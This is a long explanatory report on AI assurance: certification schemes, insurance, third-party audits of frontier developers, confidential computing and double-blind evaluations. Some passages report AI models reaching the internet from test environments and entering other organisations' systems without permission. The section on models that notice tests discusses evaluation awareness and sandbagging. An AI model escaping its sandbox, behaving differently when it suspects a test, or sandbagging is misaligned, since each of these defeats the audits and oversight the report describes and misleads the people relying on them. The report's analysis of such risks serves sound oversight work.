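To keep audits impartial, the scheme also bars auditors from helping to prepare the clients they audit, according to a seller's listing on Amazon's AWS marketplace. According to the same listing in February 2026, only one firm was accredited as an auditor, so suppliers couldn't shop around for a lenient one. BSI now offers audits for the scheme, and Sensiba has provisional accreditation. Having more auditors increases capacity but also makes it easier for suppliers to shop around.

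Another worry is that certification may be too quick to be thorough. Sigman says an AIUC-1 certificate usually takes four to eight weeks, including time to fix problems, and Zeltser notes that promises of "fast and easy" audits have damaged the credibility of SOC reports. But a quick test isn't necessarily a bad one, since software can attack an agent thousands of times in a day, which may reveal more than months of reading policies.

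Rare faults take many tests to find. An agent that fails once in 1,000 tasks has about a 61% chance of completing 500 test tasks without a failure. A buyer should therefore ask how many tests the agent faced, and of what kind, rather than how many weeks the testing took. Zeltser adds that suppliers can satisfy some of the controls on safety and effects on society with documents alone.

Certificates also become outdated. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lasts three years, but a supplier may change the model, the instructions or the tools the day after an audit. Defenders of that standard can answer that it covers the organisation, which changes more slowly than its products, and that the assessor returns every year. AIUC-1 addresses the problem more directly, with a twelve-month certificate and new tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, a certified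 vendor.

Three months is still a long time for a product that may change every week. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest test results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He also tells them to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so suppliers have considerable freedom over what they submit.

### Britain's plan for the assurance industry

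Governments can try to raise the quality of assessors instead of leaving it to the market. In its September 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the UK government estimated that the British industry added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and could add more than £18.8 billion a year by 2035.

That forecast assumes that Britain removes the barriers to widespread AI adoption. Assurance is supposed to help remove them, so the argument is partly circular. Independent assessors are a fairly small part of the assurance industry, which includes companies that check their own systems.

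The roadmap's main follow-up came in June 2026, when the government launched an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium with BCS, the professional body for computing. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) lists its aims as building trust in AI and supporting economic growth through responsible adoption. The consortium can help assessors agree on skills and ethics, but it does not currently provide a certificate that a hospital could ask for. The government that wrote the roadmap has since left office.

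### Certifying results instead of procedures

Even a strict and independent assessor may be checking the wrong thing. Papakonstantinou and colleagues, writing for the Digital Trust Council, argue that certificates should cover what an AI system does for people once it is in use, not just how carefully a company built it. A supplier might have excellent procedures and a summariser that scores well on tests, yet doctors might skim the summaries and miss more allergies than before. Under the proposed scheme, an independent body would check what happened to patients.

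A paper proposing outcome-based certification scored ten existing instruments, including laws, standards, benchmarks and labels. ISO/IEC 42001 did well on independent checking and on covering a system's whole life, but got the lowest mark for evidence of real-world impact. None of the ten requires proof that a system benefits anyone. Only the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss scheme, scored well as a signal that buyers can recognise and use. The scores are the authors' own judgements on criteria they chose, so the comparison is partly an argument for their proposal.

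The certification design borrows from medicine, which ranks evidence from expert opinion up to randomised trials, and from LEED, a four-level rating system for green buildings. A supplier could get an entry-level certificate with evidence about its procedures and risks. Higher levels would require stronger evidence of benefit.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues disagree with critics who say that companies can't measure all this. They argue that leading developers already keep test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which an outsider could check and standardise. This works better for the entry level than for the higher ones, because the supplier's logs don't record whether patients got better care, which only the hospital can find out. Results from one hospital may not apply to another with different staff, and a new supplier has no results at all.

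Other critics would leave the matter to the law because it has more authority than a voluntary label. The paper accepts this point but argues that certification can take effect before legislators catch up.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for judging both procedures and results. Assessors interview everyone from managers to the people the system affects, then rate each stage of the work against a list of good practices. The researchers tried the method on a private company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts. They concluded that it was usable and good at spotting problems particular to each system. They did not test whether good procedures lead to good results, which they call a widely accepted premise. Certificates for management systems depend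 on the same premise.

### What insurers could do with better evidence

A certificate that is too weak for the hospital may still be useful to an insurer, because the hospital can only buy the summariser or not, while an insurer can adjust its premium. Suppose a sound product leads to $10,000 of claims a year on average and an unsound one to $100,000. If 60% of products are sound, as in the earlier example, an insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge at least $46,000 a year. For a certified product, that minimum falls to about $21,000 with the weaker certificate and about $13,000 with the stricter one.

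Without certificates, suppliers with sound products may decide that $46,000 is too much and go without insurance. The insurer is then left with riskier suppliers and has to raise its price, as in Akerlof's market for used cars. With certificates, good suppliers pay less for insurance, so they have a reason to get certified even if their own customers don't ask for it.

Insurance mainly helps a buyer that couldn't survive a large loss. At a fair price, the premium equals the insurer's expected payout, so insurance doesn't make a bad purchase good. But a buyer can also treat a low premium as a favorable opinion from an insurer that has studied the product and has money at stake.

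In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) says insurers can require customers to meet a safety standard, monitor them, charge careful ones less and refuse to pay after reckless behaviour. He thinks people overstate the problem of having no past claims to learn from, because testers can attack a live AI system cheaply, which nobody could do with the first nuclear plants. Trout now works for AIUC, though he finished the research before he joined.

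Some insurers already cover AI that performs poorly. The reinsurer Munich Re agrees a target accuracy or error rate with a customer and pays if the AI falls short, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Armilla, an AI insurance specialist, covers made-up answers and poor performance up to $25 million per customer, and AIUC offers up to $50 million, though these are small sums for a large company.

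Mainstream insurers are preparing to exclude AI from ordinary policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States and is unrelated to the standards body ISO, produced an exclusion for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions that year, and cites a report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In July, the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

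Insurers don't always apply approved AI exclusions. AIG, for instance, has said it has no current plans to use its own. Most existing policies don't mention AI and therefore probably cover it. CSIS predicts that this will change as firms renew their policies, and warns that many firms will treat uninsurable uses of AI as forbidden. Buyers do seem to want cover. In a survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries, more than 90% said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it.

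The hospital also carries financial risk. OpenAI's standard business terms limit the company's liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A hospital that pays $200,000 a year and faces a $5 million claim could recover at most $200,000 from OpenAI and would have to find the rest elsewhere.

CSIS regards the most basic obstacle as insurers knowing less than their customers. Insurers can't see which models a firm uses, for what purpose, or whether its safeguards exist. Verification would help them find out, but it would do much less about the danger that a fault in one popular model causes thousands of claims at once, since certified products may share the same model. CSIS therefore wants governments to license independent verifiers and prepare public support for catastrophic losses, as the United States has done for nuclear accidents and terrorism.

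Sceptics doubt that insurers will make AI safer, even with good information. CSIS discusses two of them, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price instead of demanding better security, and arguably helped finance attackers by paying ransoms. CSIS blames this on insurers' inability to see inside their customers' systems. Trout is more hopeful, noting that insurers have recently begun to scan customers' systems continuously and now agree on some basic requirements, such as a second proof of identity at login. Both accounts suggest that insurers need to be able to check their customers from the start.

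### Whether certificates change what buyers do

Experiments on AI certificates have mixed results, and the most detailed one here found almost no effect. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let a bank's adviser invest some of it. One group got an AI adviser with no information about its quality. Another learned that their AI adviser had been certified by TÜV, an organisation Germans know for car inspections. A third learned that theirs had passed formal verification, a mathematical proof that software behaves correctly for every possible input. The rest got a certified human adviser.

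Neither the certificate nor the proof made a meaningful difference to trust in the AI, which was 3.16 out of 5 without any assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof. The average investment rose slightly, from about €51,700 without assurance to €54,500 with the certificate and €56,000 with the proof, but this could easily be chance. The only clear gain was that people shown the proof felt they understood the adviser better.

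The paper emphasizes the median investment, which was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 in the other two AI groups. However, many people chose round numbers, so a few different answers can change the median a lot. A statistical test comparing the ranking of the answers also found no significant difference.

This null result is limited because participants weren't risking their own money, and the groups were too small to reliably detect a difference of about €4,000 when individual answers varied so widely. The researchers also told the certificate group that the certificate "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", which a real advertisement would probably leave out.

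News about results had a much larger effect. Half the participants were told that their adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher in the first group, even though everyone read that market conditions had played a part. This supports the idea that people care more about outcomes than procedures, but also shows that they can easily mistake luck for quality.

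*Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay et al., 2025) cites one experiment in which labels increased trust in AI and another in which they did not. Research on online shops is similarly divided. One proposed explanation is that a label helps a moderately trustworthy product most and does little for one that people already trust or firmly distrust.

Fischer and colleagues also interviewed 16 practitioners, most of whom had some experience building AI, about AI labels that resemble the EU's energy ratings for appliances. The interviewees liked the labels' simplicity. Their trust in a label depended largely on how usable it was and how credible its issuer was, but they disagreed about whether the company itself or an outsider should issue it. All 16 had volunteered to talk about AI labels, so they were probably more interested in them than most buyers are.

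A certificate can also lead buyers to assume things it doesn't cover. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal that accountants gave to websites with sound business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products, although it didn't cover product quality. A hospital that sees a SOC 2 report and assumes that the summaries are accurate would make the same mistake.

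These experiments mostly involved individuals, but the buyers that matter most for certificates are purchasing departments. Papakonstantinou and colleagues describe how SOC 2 spread even though no law required it. Large companies began to demand independent evidence of security before choosing a vendor, and vendors that wanted their business had to supply it. Sigman reports that companies increasingly ask suppliers about AI in the same way, although his firm profits when they do. A purchasing department that requires a certificate will reject a supplier without one, even if nobody there finds the certificate convincing. SOC 2 may have led firms to buy more software, or it may only have steered them towards vendors with a report. In either case, small vendors had to pay for a report.

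## Independent audits of AI developers

A purchasing department can demand a certificate from an AI vendor, but the vendor has often built its product on another developer's model. The certifier can test how the product behaves but can't see how the developer trained the model, who can copy the weights or what other systems the developer runs. An audit of the developer would examine all of this. A few limited audits have taken place, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. The most detailed plan comes from Brundage and colleagues, who judged in January 2026 that the more demanding kinds of audit were not yet feasible.

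### What a deployer's certificate leaves out

Suppose a certifier attacks the hospital's note summariser thousands of times and the summariser passes. The developer of the underlying model could still loosen a safety filter a week later. An intruder at the developer could tamper with the model, or the developer's staff might be able to read stored patient notes. The company that sells the summariser usually can't rule any of this out, because it is only a customer of the developer.

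Faults like these can affect every product built on the model, so an audit of the developer is worth having, but it would not replace the certificate. An auditor at the developer won't discover that the summariser drops drug allergies from long letters, because that may depend on the supplier's instructions to the model and on how the hospital writes its letters. Brundage and colleagues therefore also want separate assessments of AI in high-risk settings.

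### What the audit covers

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as one in which a third party with deep, secure access to a developer's private information verifies the developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Their proposal covers companies that train frontier models or add substantially to such models' abilities, and mainly those that keep their weights private. They count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best.

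The audit deals with four kinds of risk:

- misuse, such as cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting critical files
- failures of information security, including theft of weights or customers' data and sabotage of a model
- harm that emerges from people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm

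To test this list, the researchers compared it with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. The list covered all of them except those that didn't involve frontier AI, such as accidents with self-driving cars, and those that didn't cause very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book. The second exception matters to buyers because an auditor looking for serious harm might not spend much time on invented citations, which may be what a law firm worries about most.

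The plan also calls for auditing the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can give a false impression of the rest. A developer's public chatbot may be well controlled while an internal version has fewer safeguards and wider permissions. Strong protection for the public service also doesn't show that the model weights are safe from theft. Auditors should therefore examine the company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Unexplained use of computing power may point to an undisclosed training run.

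Events in 2026 support this broad view. In *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Mascellino (2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents that occurred during testing. An auditor who looked only at products on sale would probably have missed the weaknesses behind these incidents.

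### The four assurance levels

The plan grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), from AAL-1 to AAL-4. Auditors at higher levels have more access and rely less on the developer's word. Suppose a developer claims that it tests every new model for the ability to help hackers and releases none that exceeds a set limit.

At AAL-1, "limited assurance", a small team examines one system. The team can query several versions of the model, read the model's written reasoning and switch off the filters that block harmful requests. It also gets an organisation chart, some internal documents and interviews with key staff. After three weeks, the team might report that it found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. It could catch dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. But it largely accepts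 the company's statements without checking them, so it wouldn't know whether staff follow written procedures or whether the company has another, more dangerous model.

AAL-2, "moderate assurance", takes months and relies mainly on evidence that the auditors gather themselves. They have partial access to the model's internals and see samples of training logs, records of how the company used its computing power, and the paperwork behind its decisions. They repeat some of the company's own tests, ask staff in several departments how releases happen in practice, and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. With this evidence, they could confirm that the company followed its rule for this release, and catch sloppiness or a flattering selection of test results. They still assume that the samples are representative and that nobody at the company is actively deceiving them.

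An AAL-3 ("high assurance") audit lasts for years. Auditors have full access to every model, including the weights, and may examine any system or decision. They watch training runs and releases as they happen, and compare them with records of computing use. They may then be able to say that the company has carried out no hidden training run above an agreed size. They assume that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues concede that someone who expects the company to exploit every chance to cheat wouldn't rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high.

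AAL-4, "very high assurance", is the standard the researchers think the United States and China might need to check each other's compliance with an agreement. Several audit teams work independently, inspect buildings at short notice and offer rewards to employees who report hidden computing power. Hardware produces signed reports of what it is running, and technicians take some chips apart to look for tampering. Auditors could then detect even fairly small hidden training runs, as long as well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaw and nobody invents an entirely new way to cheat. Few commercial buyers would ask for this much assurance.

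| Level | Length | Rough cost | When feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

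Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of practice at the time and recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, which could be defined as companies with a system that was within three months of the best in the past year.

A level indicates how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3 that a developer's safeguards are very poor. Buyers could easily miss this if "AAL-3" appeared in an advertisement, just as shoppers misread the WebTrust seal. Buyers also need to read the findings, but they may get only a summary, because the plan lets companies restrict the full report to their boards, executives and sometimes regulators.

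The plan protects developers' secrets with precautions used in other industries. Auditors can work at the developer's offices on computers it supplies and monitors, and a few can see the most sensitive material under a strict confidentiality agreement. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

### What exists by December 2026

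At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had the same access to frontier models as ordinary customers. Those with more access usually worked under confidential contracts, and the developer could influence what they tested and published. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, both government bodies, also test models before release. Their tests have found safety problems that developers fixed before launch. In some trials, the government testers saw the models' reasoning and internal company documents, which few private evaluators get to see. CAISI also had a role in ending the June 2026 restrictions on access to frontier models.

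President Trump expanded federal oversight in June 2026 with an executive order focused on cybersecurity. Under the order, the government asks developers for a month of access before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The procedure was voluntary and confidential. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from a group of advocates, asked the White House to publish it. A confidential review may help the government, but it gives a hospital little to rely on because the hospital can't find out what the reviewers looked for.

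The White House Accord on Super Intelligence goes further on outside checks. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Amazon and Microsoft did not sign.

Mascellino describes four layers of control in the two-page accord. Companies should monitor what their models can do and how they behave, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding.

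Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an outside assessment, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, such as a three-week check through a public interface and an AAL-2 audit. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but her description of the gap is fair.

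Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that in early December the companies each agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor may therefore start work before the company has settled its standards, which it writes itself. Brundage and colleagues consider meaningful standards, with strong incentives to comply, essential to auditing. Without them, an auditor can confirm only that a company follows its own rules, however weak they are.

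A law signed in Illinois in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. It is the first such state law, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In Congress, a discussion draft from June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), contains sections on CAISI and on independent verification. A hospital choosing a model in December 2026 can ask whether the developer has had an independent audit, but no American law yet requires developers to have had one.

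### Who pays the auditor

Like certifiers, auditors usually depend on fees from the companies they examine, which may make them lenient. Brundage and colleagues point to Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed after accounting frauds that their auditors had failed to stop. They think this risk is greatest when an auditor earns most of its money from a few large clients.

Few companies develop frontier AI, so this danger is hard to avoid. Suppose one firm audited all six signatories of the accord at $1 million each. Losing one client would cost it a sixth of its income. If one of those contracts were instead an AAL-3 audit worth several million dollars a year, that client could provide almost half of the firm's income, so auditors might be least independent when doing the deepest audits. Large accounting firms could lose a client more easily, but many of them would like to sell other services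 to the same companies.

To protect auditors' independence, the plan would have them disclose their financial ties. People would also have to wait before moving between audit firms and developers, in either direction. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit, but the plan doesn't specify who. Insurers might be suitable, since they lose money if an audit misses a serious problem.

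Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The new body would be a non-profit with standards approved by the government, and it could bar bad auditors by withdrawing their accreditation. Auditors would then have to weigh the risk of losing accreditation against the risk of losing a client, but they would still have a conflict of interest. The researchers acknowledge that financial auditing still struggles with such conflicts after the reforms that followed Enron.

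A government agency could do the audits itself. It wouldn't depend on fees, and a developer couldn't threaten to take its business elsewhere. The paper argues against relying mainly on government audits, because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with the technology, and because it would concentrate power over AI in one institution. Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that carry out assessments or would benefit from more of them, including METR, Apollo Research and AIUC. CAISI and the UK institute show that governments can do some of the technical work.

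Even a lenient outside auditor may be better than none, because an auditor who hopes for a new contract still has a reputation to protect. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which had two fatal crashes after Boeing did much of the certification itself.

### Changes after the audit

Audits become outdated just as certificates do, and a developer can make important changes without altering the weights. It can relax a filter, for example, or send some customers' questions to a cheaper model. Either change could worsen the hospital's summaries or make the summariser easier to hijack, while the audit report still looked current.

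Brundage and colleagues want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when one of them fails. An auditor might write that a finding about cyberattacks applies only while the model has no access to tools for running code. If the developer adds such a tool, the finding lapses and the auditor has to reassess the model.

How often auditors should check something depends on how fast it changes. A company's culture, security and rules for releasing models change slowly, so a thorough review once or twice a year may be enough. A new model or a serious incident should trigger its own review. Filters, settings and everyday behaviour can change at any moment, so only automatic monitoring can keep up with them. The annual audits in Illinois are therefore better suited to checking how a company is run than to checking its latest model.

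Expiry conditions are hard to set. Findings shouldn't lapse every few weeks over harmless changes, because a hospital can't keep switching its summariser off and on, but conditions that are too loose let the developer make a dangerous change without triggering them. The developer also learns of each change first and has an interest in calling it minor, so someone else needs a way to detect changes. Limited monitoring begins at AAL-2, but extensive monitoring is part of AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues considered at least very difficult in January 2026.

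Buyers also need to know when an audit finding has expired. A public register that the supplier's software checks automatically would be more useful for this than a PDF in a purchasing file.

### Models that notice tests

Frontier models often suspect that they are being tested, and audits have to allow for this. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

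That figure doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it suspected a test, but it does mean an auditor can't assume the model would act the same way in ordinary use. How much this matters depends on how often the model suspects a test there too.

If a hypothetical model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves at some rate *b* when it doesn't, an audit can understate how often it misbehaves in real use. If it suspects 96% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.04*b* of them. If it suspects a test in 20% of real tasks, it will misbehave in 0.8*b* of those, 20 times as often. One failure in 1,000 tests would then mean one in 50 real tasks. But if it suspected a test in 96% of real tasks too, the two rates would be equal and the audit would be accurate.

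*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an explainer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. It adds that people disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise. Testing is even harder when a model may detect that it is being tested, because the auditor must also make the test look like real work.

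Auditors can try to do that with realistic data and tasks. Under the plan, they would work in a secure environment where the developer can't watch or influence the tests, which also stops the company from training its next model to pass them. From AAL-2 upwards, they would examine the model's internals for signs of sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test to hide an ability. This would help if a model suspected it was being tested but left that out of its written reasoning, though the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers such methods still too unreliable.

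Another advantage of auditing the whole company is that some of the evidence doesn't depend on how the model behaves in tests. An auditor can read incident reports, find out who can copy the weights, and ask staff whether managers have ever overruled a safety decision. This evidence helps most with information security and least with unintended model behaviour, because a well-run company can still be wrong about its model.

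The most direct remedy is to keep checking the model after release, while it does real work. This could reveal behaviour that staged tests miss, and would also catch many of the changes that make an audit outdated. But the hospital might then have to let an auditor read patient notes that it wants to keep private.

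## Keeping data and models secret while they are in use

Confidential computing lets a program run where neither the auditor nor the cloud host can look, so the program can monitor a model without anyone reading the patient notes. Several large companies now sell or test AI services built on confidential computing, and with careful engineering it slows a model by only a few per cent. It protects the notes well from curious staff, but much less well from a host willing to tamper with the machine.

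### Why ordinary encryption isn't enough

Ordinary encryption protects the hospital's notes on disk and as they cross the network. But a model can't summarise encrypted text, so the server has to decrypt the notes first. Kerner (2026) explains in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the decrypted text then sits in memory, where the host's operating system and anyone with privileged access to the machine can read it. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the same people can also read the summary and the model's weights.

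In theory, the server could work directly on the scrambled text, a technique called homomorphic encryption. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) puts the slowdown at up to 10,000 times, so a summary that normally takes five seconds could take about 14 hours. Confidential computing is a compromise in which the server decrypts the notes, but only inside a hardware-protected area called an enclave or a trusted execution environment.

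### One request, step by step

Suppose the hospital sends one patient's letter to a summariser on a rented server. The steps below mostly follow *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026).

1. When the manufacturer makes the processor, it burns secret numbers into the chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that vouches for the matching public key.
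2. When the protected area starts, the machine measures each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the program that runs the model. The measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software.
3. The protected area creates a fresh pair of keys. The chip puts the public key and the fingerprints into a report and signs it. This signed report is the attestation.
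4. The hospital's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. It also looks for a random number that it sent moments earlier, so the host can't pass off an old report as a new one.
5. If everything matches, the hospital's software encrypts the letter so that only this protected area can read it. If the server already holds an encrypted copy of the letter, the hospital releases the decryption key instead.
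6. The model reads the letter and writes the summary. The processor encrypts everything it keeps in main memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the protected area shuts down. It also encrypts its traffic with the GPU, the chip that does most of the model's arithmetic.
7. The protected area encrypts the summary and sends it back, and only the hospital can decrypt it.

The check in step 4 is only useful if the hospital knows which fingerprints to expect. Trask and colleagues recommend publishing the source code in a form that always produces the same program, and therefore the same fingerprint, whoever builds it. The hospital can build the program itself or rely on someone who has. If the host substitutes different software, a single honest person can expose it by rebuilding the program and publishing the resulting fingerprint.

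The hospital's staff don't have to do any of this by hand. *confidential processing* (jer and extro, 2026) describes a private journal app that sends work to a protected server when the user's computer is too old. The app sends nothing if any check fails. The expected fingerprints are part of its open-source code, so the company can't change them without visibly releasing a new version.

Customers still have to trust the manufacturer about the lowest layers of software on the processor, which are closed. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud host and the chip maker would have to work together to read the letter. The closed layers are also the same for every customer, which makes it hard for a host to use them against a particular hospital.

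### Two owners, one protected area

The same steps can protect a developer's weights. Suppose the developer wants to put its model in a data centre that a local company runs in the hospital's country. It sends the weights encrypted and releases the key only after the protected area has proved which software it is running. The hospital does the same with its letter. The weights and the letter are decrypted only inside the protected area, so the local company handles only encrypted copies. Anthropic's design for confidential inference, which it published with the security company Irregular (then called Pattern Labs), is meant to protect both weights and users' data.

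Both sides have to approve the code, because a protected area would also run a program that copies the letter to the developer. This is a problem when the code that runs the model is itself a trade secret. Trask and colleagues propose letting the developer black out parts of the code, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list of basic mathematical operations, none of which could send data out. The hospital then knows that the hidden code can't leak the letter, without learning how the model works.

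Encryption does not protect a user, such as a hospital, from losing access, because whoever runs the server can still switch it off.

### The services on offer

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. At first it ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres. In June 2026, Apple announced that it would also use Google Cloud machines with Nvidia GPUs. InfoQ (2026) describes the rollout as a preview over the summer, with Apple's own servers running in parallel. In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple promises to publish all the software for inspection and give outside researchers access to live machines. A user's device will accept only software that Apple has approved, so the user doesn't have to check anything.

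Google has a similar service, Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on Google's own AI chips for features on phones. Google hired the security firm NCC Group (2025) to examine the system, and ten consultants spent a total of 100 working days on the review. They found a timing leak that could sometimes reveal which user had sent a request. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google rated the risk as low because the large number of simultaneous users makes the signal noisy. The review excluded the AMD confidential-computing platform, so it didn't test the protection that much of the rest of the system relies on.

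*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) reports that Microsoft's cloud service runs a language model in a protected area and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the standing instructions. The Canadian developer Cohere added confidential computing to its dedicated service in September 2026 at no extra charge. Kerner reports that every answer comes with an attestation, and that Cohere plans to make the software open source. Until it does, customers can more easily confirm which software is running than what it does with their data.

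OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November, according to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026). The product is at the alpha stage and has no published price, according to *OpenAI测试“私密推理”* (凤凰网科技, 2026), from a Chinese news site. A companion feature runs automated safety checks on customers' traffic without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. Without such checks, a developer that can't see any traffic couldn't detect misuse.

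In September, Anthropic announced a different arrangement, in which customers' data stays in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys and automated monitoring sends warnings to the customer instead of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and traffic. The arrangement addresses control over stored data, which is a separate problem from hiding data while the model processes it.

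### Secret tests for secret models

Confidential computing could also hide a developer's weights from an auditor and the auditor's test questions from the developer. A developer that has seen the questions may train on them, even by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models.

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how each side first gave the other a fake version of its secret material. A researcher wrote the test code with the fakes, both organisations approved it, and the code then ran on the real material in a protected area.

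The team also used stand-ins for the "real" material. GPT-2, an old public model, replaced one of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on a call. Moving the files and running the test took only 71 seconds, and people used the rest to agree on what to run. The pilot also left the model's architecture visible, which a developer of a secret model would want to avoid.

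A second pilot in 2026 used material that was actually secret. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that AVERI, an AI auditing institute, and Singapore's AI safety institute had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished questions. AVERI's questions, which no model had processed before, covered dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* calls this the central milestone that the 2024 pilot had not reached.

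The evidence was still incomplete. Some of Google's code stayed closed because rewriting it with open parts would have taken too much work, so AVERI couldn't inspect everything. Google's own services also signed and checked the attestation report, so AVERI knowingly relied partly on Google for proof that Google couldn't see its questions. The model was small and ran on a single GPU, whereas frontier models need many machines working together.

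Still, the pilot is good evidence that an auditor can test a proprietary model without either side handing over its secrets in the usual way. NIST's *Announcement* describes an agreement under which CAISI, the US agency's AI testing centre, will research such methods with OpenMined.

### How much slower it is

Measured slowdowns vary widely, and the settings seem to matter as much as the hardware. Chrapek and colleagues found a modest slowdown on Nvidia's H100, the first GPU with confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a much larger one on a rented Google Cloud machine. Asad and Grunseid tested the newer B200, with up to eight GPUs in one server.

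| Study | GPU | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | 4–8% less output |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15–17% less output, and 22–28% longer until the first word |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | 1–3% if well configured, 30–40% with standard software settings |

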